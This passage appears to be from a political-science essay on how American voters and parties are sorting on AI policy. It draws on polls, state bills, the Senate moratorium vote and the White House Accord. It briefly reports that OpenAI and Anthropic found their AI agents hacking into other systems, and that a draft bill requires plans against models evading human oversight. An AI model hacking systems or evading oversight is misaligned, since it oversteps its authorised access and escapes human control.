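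Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman found an exception in *Changing Sides or Changing Minds?* (2006), which followed the same Americans from 1992 to 1996 and examined their views on abortion, government services and government help for African Americans. People who saw a difference between the parties on an issue and cared a lot about it tended to change party. Those who saw a difference but didn't care much about the issue changed their opinion, and those who saw no difference did neither. On AI, most voters in 2026 were probably in this last group or close to it. If the parties' positions become clearer while AI remains a low priority for voters, voters should change their opinions to fit their party. If AI also becomes a leading issue, some should start to change party.

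### Whether leaders or voters set the direction

Edward Carmines and James Stimson set out the top-down account in *Issue Evolution* (1989), using the example of race. In the 1950s, Republicans in Congress supported civil rights at least as much as Democrats did. In 1964, President Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, signed the Civil Rights Act, and his Republican challenger, Barry Goldwater, opposed it. Over many years, the two parties' activists divided, the public came to see the parties as different on race, and voters' racial views and party loyalties aligned. Much of the alignment came from new voters replacing older ones. Carmines and Stimson thought that few issues follow this path, because an issue has to stay prominent for a long time and be simple enough for people to react to without much knowledge.

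Alan Abramowitz and Kyle Saunders put more weight on voters in a 1998 article in the *Journal of Politics*, and Saunders returned to the argument in his 2026 essay *AIPolitics 18*. He accepts that race started the realignment and that politicians moved first, but he thinks many voters already had consistent liberal or conservative views. When the parties became distinct enough in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, these voters kept their opinions and switched to the party that suited them.

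Saunders draws a different prediction about AI from each account. If change comes from the top, party leaders decide what kind of issue AI becomes, and voters follow their lead. If it comes from below, voters divide according to their existing views on technology, lost jobs, regulation and innovation, regardless of who controls policy. He expects the second outcome, in which people with consistent views on these subjects end up in the party whose leaders share them.

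Carmines and Stimson agree with Levendusky and Lenz that politicians make their positions clear before voters sort, so checking whether politicians moved first can't help us choose either account. The two accounts differ on whether voters had settled views beforehand, and whether voters give up those views or their party when the two conflict. On race, many white Southerners kept their views and left the Democratic Party. The prediction that voters will adopt their leaders' view of AI is closer to Levendusky and Lenz than to Carmines and Stimson.

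The accounts also predict the same thing whenever leaders take the side their voters already favor. Both predict that a Republican who dislikes regulation will oppose AI regulation after hearing Trump oppose it. A better test is a case where a leader goes against his own voters, as Trump did in September 2026 when he rejected a slowdown. Two days later, a poll of 1,007 likely voters titled *Trump and AI* found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Only 18% of Republicans put innovation first.

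Republicans had not fallen in line with Trump, but this supports the bottom-up account less than it first appears to, because more than half of them didn't know his priority or had it backwards. When the poll asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first, only 42% of Republicans said innovation, while 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure. Lenz's research gives no reason to expect people to follow a position they haven't noticed. In the same poll, 42% of Republicans weren't sure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI, although 77% approved of his performance as president. The question about respondents' own priority was also easy to answer cautiously, because it didn't mention anything the country would lose by putting safety first.

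A panel study could settle the matter by re-interviewing these Republicans after they learned Trump's position. If they moved toward innovation, the top-down prediction would be right. If they still preferred safety and came to disapprove of Trump on AI, the result would support Saunders.

Voters are uncertain about the parties as well as about Trump. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that Republicans had a small lead in a New York Times/Siena poll on which party voters trusted more to handle AI. By October, according to the Associated Press, few people thought either party had an advantage. Both accounts of sorting require voters to see a difference between the parties, so neither would predict much sorting by October.

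Surveys from 2025 found little partisan division over AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarized issue, although the parties differed in their trust in scientists. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* used a panel from 2023 to 2025 to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, but politics affected those views less than it affected views of the other two groups.

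In a follow-up essay, *AIPolitics 19*, Saunders says that AI will enter party politics the way trade and immigration did. The trade example counts against his own account. Republican politicians had long supported free trade more strongly than Democratic politicians, but many Republican voters turned against it after Trump attacked the country's trade agreements. Anyone predicting the partisan gap on trade from Republicans' traditional belief in free markets would have got its direction wrong.

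Saunders also suggests that AI might bother Democrats in particular because many of them have college degrees, which AI could make less valuable. He reports that in spring 2026 about 20% of Democrats viewed AI favorably and 56% unfavorably, while Republicans were evenly split at 33% each. But he points out that older, white Democrats account for much of this hostility, and that younger graduates, whose degrees are arguably most exposed, are slightly more favorable. If the threat to degrees were driving the hostility, we would expect the opposite. He attributes some of the Democratic reaction to dislike of the people most visibly associated with AI, such as Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel. This explanation belongs to the top-down account, because it has Democrats reacting to a cue from the other side.

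The economist Arnold Kling objected that AI matters to hardly anyone except college-educated Democrats, and Saunders largely agreed. Saunders now limits his claim that AI has split the parties down the middle to donors, officials and policy specialists. He thinks ordinary voters are fitting AI into their existing loyalties. He says this could change if unemployment rises by about two percentage points and people clearly blame AI, or if the revolt against data centers widens. If either happens and voters still don't sort on AI within one or two election cycles, he says, his theory was wrong.

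The theory will be tested only if one of these developments occurs, and perhaps neither will. Kling's own prediction, that Democrats will boo any pro-AI speaker at their 2028 convention, can be checked on a fixed date. But the result would mostly be evidence about activists, who are the people who attend conventions. In Carmines and Stimson's account, activists divide well before ordinary voters do.

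### What people believed before the parties took sides

The bottom-up account holds only if voters had beliefs about AI before politicians told them what to think. Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez, Bonikowski and Loewen looked for such beliefs in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (*Public Opinion Quarterly*, 2026), asking 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would gain and who would lose from AI. YouGov ran the survey in November 2023 (Magistro 2026, *Mapping the Mindsets*). The questions covered whether AI would help or replace workers and whether it would raise or lower wages and hiring. They also covered consumer prices and product quality (Dolan 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*).

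The researchers grouped people with a method called latent class analysis. It assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, or classes, and that people in the same class have the same chance of giving each answer. The chance of any particular set of answers is then:

chance of the set = sum over all classes of (size of the class × chance of the first answer in that class × chance of the second answer in that class × …)

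A computer searches for the class sizes, and the chances of each answer within each class, that best reproduce the answers people gave. Each person can then be matched to a class. Suppose there are two classes of equal size. In one, 90% say that AI will replace workers and 80% say that it will lower wages. In the other, the figures are 20% and 10%. Someone who gives both answers has a 97% chance of belonging to the first, more pessimistic class, because 0.9 × 0.8 is 0.72 and 0.2 × 0.1 is only 0.02. Researchers choose the number of classes by comparing how well different numbers fit, so the classes are a useful summary and needn't correspond to groups that people would recognize.

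Borwein and colleagues settled on four groups. "Complementers" think AI will make workers more capable, "Substituters" think it will replace them, and "Uncertains" don't know what to expect. Magistro says the "Skeptics" doubt AI will have the effects people promise, while the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* says they lack decisive views. The difference matters for politics because a party should find it much easier to win over people with no firm view than people who think the whole subject is hype.

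Substituters were more likely to favor taxes on automation, limits on immigration and heavy regulation of AI, all of which might delay job losses. Complementers preferred to help workers adapt through retraining and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. Borwein and colleagues report that beliefs about AI's winners and losers were already aligned with political preferences and divided voters along existing party lines.

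The survey was taken in November 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI was only a few days old and Trump had not yet returned to office, so few people can have learned their views of AI's effects on wages from a party. If those views already matched people's politics, the most likely explanation is that people applied their existing views of business, government and jobs, as Saunders would predict.

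But a single survey can only show that party and belief match at one moment, so Dolan overstates the result in writing that voters "are already sorting themselves." The sample also combined Americans with Canadians, who have different parties and leaders.

The Substituters also may not belong naturally to either American party. Immigration limits are a Republican policy, while heavy regulation and taxes on business are closer to the Democrats. Either party could offer these voters half of what they want without changing its platform. That makes them available to whichever party first persuades them that it takes the threat to their jobs seriously, so politicians' choices would matter a great deal.

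Early leanings on AI can also change. In an experiment by the same team, about 6,000 Americans and Canadians compared the effects of AI with those of globalization. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, found that people, especially Democrats, preferred AI to moving jobs abroad. By 2026, Democrats had a worse opinion of AI than Republicans did. Both results can be true, because people can prefer AI to offshoring and dislike both. But the experiment alone gave no reason to expect that Democrats would become the more hostile party.

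Politicians may not share their voters' starting point either. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and found systematic differences in how they thought AI would affect companies, consumers and workers. So at least some voters had formed views their leaders didn't share, and the two accounts make different predictions in that situation.

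Magistro plans four short surveys of 2,000 Americans each over 18 months. The Russell Sage Foundation, which is paying for them, says they will show whether beliefs about AI shift differently across partisan groups. If YouGov interviews the same people each time, the surveys could also distinguish people who change their views on AI from people who change parties.

### What made state AI bills partisan

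Whether voters follow leaders or their own commitments, AI becomes partisan more easily when it gets attached to something the parties already fight about. Jacobson and colleagues identify four features of a bill that can set off this kind of conflict, which they call partisan triggers:

- the problem that the bill is supposed to solve
- the policy tool it uses, such as a disclosure rule or a ban
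- the stakeholders who take part in the debate
- the policy subsystem it falls into, meaning the established set of officials, interest groups and habits around an area such as policing or insurance

Because AI is new and touches many policy areas, a bill's supporters have some choice about which area to place it in. Jacobson and colleagues, who studied laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022, call the search for a friendly area "subsystem shopping."

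| Law | What it required | What the debate was about | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the workings of tools that assess defendants before trial | Transparency, after the sponsor dropped a rule against bias | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent when AI reviews a job applicant's video interview | Privacy | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race from employers that rely on AI to choose whom to interview | Racial bias and burdens on business | A small group of Republicans opposed |
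| Colorado, 2021 | Tests by insurers of how their use of AI affects customers | Racial discrimination in insurance | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition systems for police and schools | Accuracy, bias and privacy | Support from some Republicans |

The Idaho bill shows how much the stated problem can affect a bill's support. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, first wanted to require proof that the tools were free of bias. Other legislators denied that racial bias was a problem, and the bill barely got through its committee. Chaney then argued that people should at least be able to see inside the "black box," an issue on which legislators had no established party position. He removed the bias requirement, and the bill won every vote.

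The bail industry also helped him. Companies that sell bail insurance lose business when these tools lead courts to release defendants without bail. Their trade group, the American Bail Coalition, helped draft the bill and testified for it. Republican legislators told Jacobson and colleagues that they gave much more weight to private companies than Democrats did. This can lead them to support regulation when it protects an established business from AI.

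The two Colorado laws are the most useful comparison because the same state passed them a year apart. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the insurance bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer or economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only two industry witnesses opposed it. The facial recognition law was arguably stricter, because it stopped purchases outright, yet it divided the parties less, so a strict policy tool doesn't guarantee a partisan fight. But the bills also differed in the problem they addressed, the witnesses and the policy area, and we can't tell which difference mattered most.

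The study also covers only bills that became law. If party conflict blocked other AI bills, the study understates how partisan the issue was.

The survey of legislators shows a similar pattern. Asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and 65% of all legislators wanted to start regulating right away. The parties disagreed more about how to regulate. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31 points less likely to support giving the government more staff and expertise on AI.

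| Use of AI | Democrats who said risks outweigh benefits | Republicans who said so | Partisan gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | +36 |
| Policing | 51% | 18% | +33 |
| Automation of jobs | 30% | 18% | +12 |
| Personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% | +5 |
| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% | −3 |

Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part, so the margin of error on a gap between them is as much as 18 points. The gaps on weapons and policing are clearly real, but the gap on jobs, which many voters worry about most, might not be. The two large gaps involve the military and the police, which the parties disagreed about long before AI arrived.

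None of these laws dealt with the danger that people might lose control of advanced AI, but the triggers suggest how the parties would react to it. Like Idaho's black box, loss of control is a new problem with no party history, so voters and politicians in both parties can worry about it freely. Remedies may divide them, however. The cabinet-level agency that Abdul El-Sayed proposed in his Senate campaign is a much bigger version of the staff and expertise that divided state legislators by 31 points. Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement on light rules may be a "pseudo-consensus." Republicans may accept a disclosure rule to avoid stricter rules, while Democrats accept it as a first step toward them.

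### Competition with China

By 2026, AI had also become part of the parties' dispute over how the United States should deal with other countries. Balara reports that in a May Fox News poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public interest first, a gap of 6 points. On whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, the gap among the same respondents was about 20 points, with about six in ten Democrats in favor and about six in ten Republicans preferring to act independently.

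Politico's September poll asked more directly about slowing down at the risk of falling behind other countries, and Goddard reported that respondents split. In the same poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. If no more than half accepted a slowdown, then at least 13% of respondents saw that possibility and still didn't accept one.

That position can be perfectly consistent. Someone who weighs up a slowdown should favor it if:

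fall in the chance of an AI disaster × how bad the disaster would be > rise in the chance that China leads × how bad a Chinese lead would be

Suppose two voters agree that a slowdown would cut the chance of a disaster by 2 percentage points and raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 30 points. Each should favor the slowdown only if a disaster would be more than 15 times as bad as a Chinese lead. A voter who thinks a Chinese lead would mean some lost exports will easily conclude that it is, but one who expects China to use its lead to dominate the world may not. The two could agree on every question about the danger of AI and still disagree about slowing it down.

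In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Half of men and 36% of women said the same, and people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely to say so as people under 30. Since men and older people lean Republican, some of the difference between the parties probably comes from age and sex.

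Concern about China also comes from both parties. Biden wanted to keep advanced AI away from China too, but the two sides draw different policies from that concern. ArcaMax describes the race with China as one of the most popular Republican arguments for less regulation, and quotes the Trump administration's AI plan, which says companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape." The same report includes a warning that people use the race to justify many other policies, including preemption, faster construction and export controls. Voters may therefore hear about China from both parties but hear it used against AI regulation mostly from Republicans.

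The argument doesn't persuade everyone. In April 2026, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose the lead, although Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. In October, about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was a highly important task for the government, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Associated Press. Stricter rules also sound like less of a sacrifice than a slowdown, which may be why a majority supported them in the April poll while respondents to Politico's poll were split.

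Trump called the warnings about AI exaggerated, but he also said that a slowdown would help China. A Republican who is frightened of AI can reject the first argument and accept the second, so the China argument makes it easier to side with him. If Republicans start to follow Trump, we should therefore expect the partisan gap to widen first on questions that ask people to choose between safety and the American lead. Answers about whether AI is dangerous should change later, if at all.

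## What federal decisions have told voters, from Biden's order to the 99–1 vote and after

A federal decision can act as a party cue only if voters hear about it and connect it with a party. Polls that measured how many people noticed particular decisions on AI are hard to find, but the poll taken two days after Trump rejected a slowdown gives a rough idea. In that poll, 42% of Republicans correctly said that he put innovation first, and 28% had it backwards. Some of the 42% were presumably guessing, and if as many Republicans guessed right as wrong, only about 14% knew the answer. Most earlier federal decisions on AI got less attention than that remark, so an even smaller share of voters probably learned of them.

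### Biden's order and its repeal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its main duty concerning advanced AI fell on the companies that build the largest models. Any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, probably more than any model then on the market had used, had to notify the government and hand over the results of its safety tests. The order also told federal agencies to:

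- write standards for testing AI systems
- develop guidance on labeling AI-generated content
- reduce the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure
- keep AI from worsening discrimination in areas such as housing and public benefits

The last item matters because racial discrimination was one of the subjects that made state AI bills partisan. By including it, the order added a very old party dispute to a new problem. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Neither objection is about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Voters who noticed the promise learned that Republicans opposed Biden's order, but not what the party thought of the risk.

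A poll from about the same week shows how much difference this makes. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute asked nearly 1,000 people what Trump should do about AI in a second term. Robertson (2024) reported the results for Politico in *What voters want on AI from Trump*. The last row compares Democrats with Republicans, and the others compare people who supported Biden with people who supported Trump.

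| Answer | Democratic side | Republican side | Partisan gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put protecting Americans from AI ahead of beating China | 48% | 48% | 0 |
| Make the rules as strict as possible | 30% | 31% | −1 |
| Remove barriers, but add rules to make AI safe | 35% | 44% | −9 |
| Remove all rules on AI | 5% | 3% | +2 |
| Repeal Biden's order | about 23% | 43% | −20 |

With samples of this size, the margin of error on each gap is around 7 points. The two sides wanted similar rules but disagreed about repealing an order that contained some such rules. The obvious explanation is that the order was Biden's, though a Republican could also have wanted the safety tests and disliked the parts about discrimination. But the result resembles the Demand Progress poll on preemption, in which the gap was much wider once a question named the parties.

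Even with the party label, fewer than half of Republicans wanted the repeal that their platform had just promised. Trump's other positions had less support. He had suggested that environmental rules would hold AI back, but only 33% of his voters agreed with easing rules on power generation for AI, while 37% disagreed. About 31% agreed with his running mate, JD Vance, that freely available models were a remedy for political bias in AI. Without a control group, these figures can't measure the effect of a cue, but they give no sign that Trump's voters had adopted his positions on AI by the summer of 2024.

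Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write a plan for American dominance in AI within 180 days. A Republican president cancelling a Democratic president's policy is a clear party cue, but few voters are likely to have noticed the revocation. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other actions in the same document, and on the same day he pardoned about 1,500 people charged over the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

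### The moratorium in the budget bill

The House passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws on May 22, 2025, as a short passage in a tax and spending bill of more than 1,000 pages. The vote was 215 to 214, with no Democrats in favor. Members were voting on taxes, health insurance and immigration enforcement, so the party split is weak evidence of their views on AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it, and most voters probably didn't know either.

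Senate Republicans planned to pass the bill through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but requires each provision to affect the federal budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal money. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes how the moratorium changed.

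| Version | Length | How it worked | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House bill, May | 10 years | Barred states from regulating AI | Passed by the House |
| Senate bill, June | 10 years | Withheld broadband or AI infrastructure subsidies from states that regulated AI | Removed on July 1 |
| Compromise, late June | 5 years | Kept the link to federal money but exempted some laws, such as those protecting children and musicians | Withdrawn before a vote |

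The compromise was between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state has a law against copying an artist's voice with AI. Critics said that, despite its exemptions, states would still have lost the power to enforce any rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. On Monday night, June 30, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, in an amendment to remove the whole provision. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* also lists Ed Markey, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, among the amendment's sponsors.

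Voters who followed the dispute would have seen well-known Republicans on both sides. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) names Trump's technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, among the moratorium's supporters and calls it the top priority of large companies including Microsoft and Meta. Most Republican governors opposed it, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. Trump's position reached the public mainly through Cruz, who said the president had called the compromise "a terrific agreement."

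The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, and Cruz voted with the majority. The only vote to keep it came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed Trump's tax bill as a whole. Two days earlier, Tillis had said that not seeking reelection gave him "pure freedom" to judge issues for himself, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

### What the 99–1 vote can show

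The 99–1 vote is consistent with anywhere from 4 to 52 Republican senators really wanting the moratorium gone, so it doesn't prove that the parties agreed about AI. Republicans held 53 seats. If all 47 senators on the Democratic side opposed the moratorium, Blackburn needed only four Republicans, including herself, to reach 51 votes. The other 49 then couldn't save the provision, and voting to keep it would only have given future opponents material for a campaign ad.

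There is also some evidence that the Senate nearly approved a five-year compromise moratorium instead. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, likewise describes momentum behind the deal until she left. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), however, reports that the provision had struggled to find enough support. If Cruz was right, the same senators could have approved the compromise that night, perhaps on a party-line vote. Political scientists might then have cited the vote as the start of party conflict over AI, even though every senator's opinion of AI would have been the same.

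Senators also had many reasons for opposing the moratorium. Blackburn said states were protecting children and entertainers while Congress did nothing. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell mentioned robocalls and deepfakes and hoped for a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership." The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that some Republicans feared for jobs and states' rights, and Axios found that others worried their states would lose internet grants. A senator could oppose the moratorium for any of these reasons without believing that people could lose control of advanced AI.

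Once the deal had failed, no senator who planned to run again voted to keep the moratorium. This suggests that senators thought it unpopular, but the evidence is modest because by then they had nothing to lose by opposing it.

Because the vote came from both parties, as a cue it should have brought their voters together or left them alone. But politicians described it in quite different ways:

- Markey said that Congress had refused to "pad the pockets of Big Tech billionaires," according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).
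- Sanders called it a win for Republican governors and for Trump's bill, even though Trump had reportedly liked the provision.
- Cruz blamed China, California's Democratic governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups" that wanted "woke AI."

Only Cruz tried to present opposition to the moratorium as a Democratic position, and he had to leave out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who also opposed it. A Republican who heard Governor Sanders instead would have learned that loyal Republicans wanted states to regulate AI.

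Few voters probably heard either of them. The Senate had already taken at least 45 votes in that session, and later the same day it passed the tax bill 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. Most news coverage was about the bill's effects on taxes and Medicaid.

### How little party leaders had said

Voters had few other chances to learn where the parties stood. Battiston and colleagues, whose experiment tested political statements about AI, also collected the Facebook posts of Trump, Biden and Kamala Harris from 2020 to November 2025 and both parties' 2024 platforms. They assigned each post to the topic whose associated words appeared most often in it. AI and automation did not feature prominently in either the posts or the platforms. The 16-page Republican platform, for example, had only two sentences on AI, one of which was the promise to repeal Biden's order.

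This method probably understates how often AI came up, because a post about jobs that also mentioned AI would usually count as a post about jobs. By then, Trump also preferred his own network, Truth Social, to Facebook. And the study covers only presidents and candidates, so it leaves out the governors and senators who argued about the moratorium. Still, presidents and candidates are the politicians most voters hear from, and AI was a very small part of what they said.

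Battiston and colleagues suggest that politicians avoided AI because they had little to gain from discussing it. They asked people whether they would sign an online petition about AI and automation. Among Americans, reading either an optimistic or a balanced statement reduced the share willing to sign by about 5 percentage points, while reading a pessimistic one had no clear effect. A politician who wants to energize supporters would do better to choose another subject. These responses date from late 2024, however, and a politician in 2026 could point to job losses, data centers or hacking by AI systems instead of speaking about automation in general.

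### Preemption becomes Trump's own policy

Trump took a much clearer position in November 2025. In a post on Truth Social, he demanded one federal standard for AI in place of 50 state ones and suggested that Congress put it in the annual defense bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were already looking for support for such language. They failed again, and Congress left preemption out of the bill.

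Trump then acted alone, issuing an order on December 11, 2025. He told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws, and he instructed Sacks and the head of the White House science office to propose a national framework. According to Toscano and Stone, the framework was supposed to be "minimally burdensome" for AI companies. Under the order, the proposal should leave state child safety laws alone, which dealt with one of the main objections to the moratorium.

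Unlike the Senate vote, this order carried only the president's name. It also gave other Republicans a reason to present their own plans as his. Blackburn, who had led the opposition to the moratorium, called her proposal for a national law the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The acronym's full form includes "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos." Republican voters who had heard Blackburn argue in July that states should regulate AI could now hear her describe state rules as a source of chaos.

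Toscano and Stone's survey, published in January 2026, suggests that Republicans hadn't yet followed Trump on preemption. In the survey, 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral about a candidate who supported limits on state AI laws. In the six states the survey studied closely, Republicans were more negative, especially in Michigan and Louisiana. The survey's publisher opposes preemption, but the survey assigned positions at random, which makes the comparison between them hard to bias. The question didn't say that Trump supported preemption, though, so these voters may not have known they were disagreeing with him.

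The White House sent Congress its AI policy framework in March 2026. According to an unreviewed, machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the framework would create no new regulator to take over from the states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, even though Trump had warned them six months earlier not to.

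In Congress, however, preemption stopped being purely Republican. On June 4, 2026, three House Republicans and three House Democrats released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its leaders were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a trade between state and federal rules:

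- For three years, states could not regulate the development of AI models, although they could still regulate how people use them.
- Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.
- The plans would have to cover the risk of a model evading human oversight.
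- Developers that broke the safety rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

This was the first of these proposals to directly address loss of control, and it had equal support from both parties. But groups that worry about AI risk attacked it because of the preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), whose president is a former Democratic congressman, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation." The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but still opposed it. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

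Democratic voters got a fairly clear cue on preemption, since most prominent Democrats opposed it and those who didn't were attacked by their own side. The cue on federal rules for dangerous AI was much weaker, because the fight over state laws drew attention away from it. Someone who wants strict federal rules could oppose the draft for replacing state laws or support it for its audits and fines, so opinion on preemption is a poor guide to opinion on AI risk.

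By September, Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills, some meant to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but saw no quick way to a law. Voters learn very little about where each party stands from bills that never reach a vote. Preemption was still in dispute in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt at it since Trump's order.

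### The Accord and a less consistent message

The administration kept its position on state laws but changed its position on federal oversight. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced new AI models, which implied that these models might be harmful. But voters couldn't see what the reviews involved. In September, a coalition was still asking Trump to publish the framework behind the order (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

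Trump took a much more public step on September 29, about two weeks after he had called warnings about AI exaggerated. He signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The companies also promised to keep their AI tools from hacking into other systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their own AI agents doing. Trump called the agreement morally binding, which means that nobody can enforce it in court.

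The voluntary safety pact is probably the federal decision on AI since 2023 that voters noticed most. Trump took questions for about 30 minutes on the White House driveway, with the heads of the AI companies behind him and Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson beside him, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The midterm elections were five weeks away. The same article cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from earlier that month in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good.

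The event was clearly tied to one party, but its policy was not, because Biden had also announced voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023, including outside testing of their systems. People at the event also disagreed about what the Accord meant. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and treated the matter as settled. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Accord only "a start," and its text mentions possible future "laws or regulations." Trump said he might set up a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but promised not to "stifle" the technology.

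The table shows what an attentive voter could have learned from each of the administration's main actions.

| Action | Is AI dangerous? | Should the federal government oversee it? | Should states regulate it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orders of January 2025 | No clear position | Less than under Biden | No clear position |
| Order of December 2025 | No clear position | Lightly | Mostly not |
| Framework of March 2026 | No clear position | Without a new regulator | Mostly not |
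| Order of June 2026 | Enough to justify reviews | Through voluntary reviews | No clear position |
| Trump's remarks of September 13, 2026 | Less than critics claim | Not by slowing it down | No clear position |
| Accord of September 29, 2026 | Enough to justify audits | By having companies police themselves | No clear position |

So the administration's cue did become less clear, but only on some questions. By 2026, anyone who followed the news could tell that Trump opposed most state AI laws and any slowdown. It was harder to tell whether he thought AI needed safeguards. Before June 2026, he mostly acted as if rules were an obstacle. Afterwards, he called for reviews and audits but also dismissed people who warned of the danger.

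This changes what the divided-party formula predicts. If Trump himself sends both messages, his extra influence over Republicans strengthens both, and the result depends on which message is more persuasive. Warnings were more persuasive across Battiston and colleagues' three countries combined, but the two messages were about equally persuasive among Americans, whose support for government intervention rose by 6.3 points after the pessimistic statement and fell by 5.7 after the optimistic one.

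The Accord most resembles the experiment's balanced statement, in which a politician promised to promote AI and also protect workers from it. Among Americans, that statement raised support for intervention by 2.8 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. The Accord therefore probably changed Republicans' average opinion on regulation very little, even if many of them heard about it.

The Accord makes later polls harder to interpret. Before it, a Republican who wanted outside audits of AI companies was asking for more than Trump had publicly supported. Afterwards, the same answer could come from a Republican who disagreed with Trump or one who was following him. To tell them apart, pollsters would have to ask about something Trump still rejects, such as a slowdown or stricter state laws, and whether people know his position.

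## Divisions over AI within each party

The two parties' officials began to disagree sharply about AI only recently. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* compares surveys of about 500 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and a similar number a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, which halved the partisan gap from 32 points to 16. If each survey included about 200 officials from each party, the margin of error on that change is about 12 points, so the gap probably did narrow. Officials in both parties expected similar effects from AI and disagreed mainly about remedies, such as higher corporate taxes or wage subsidies.

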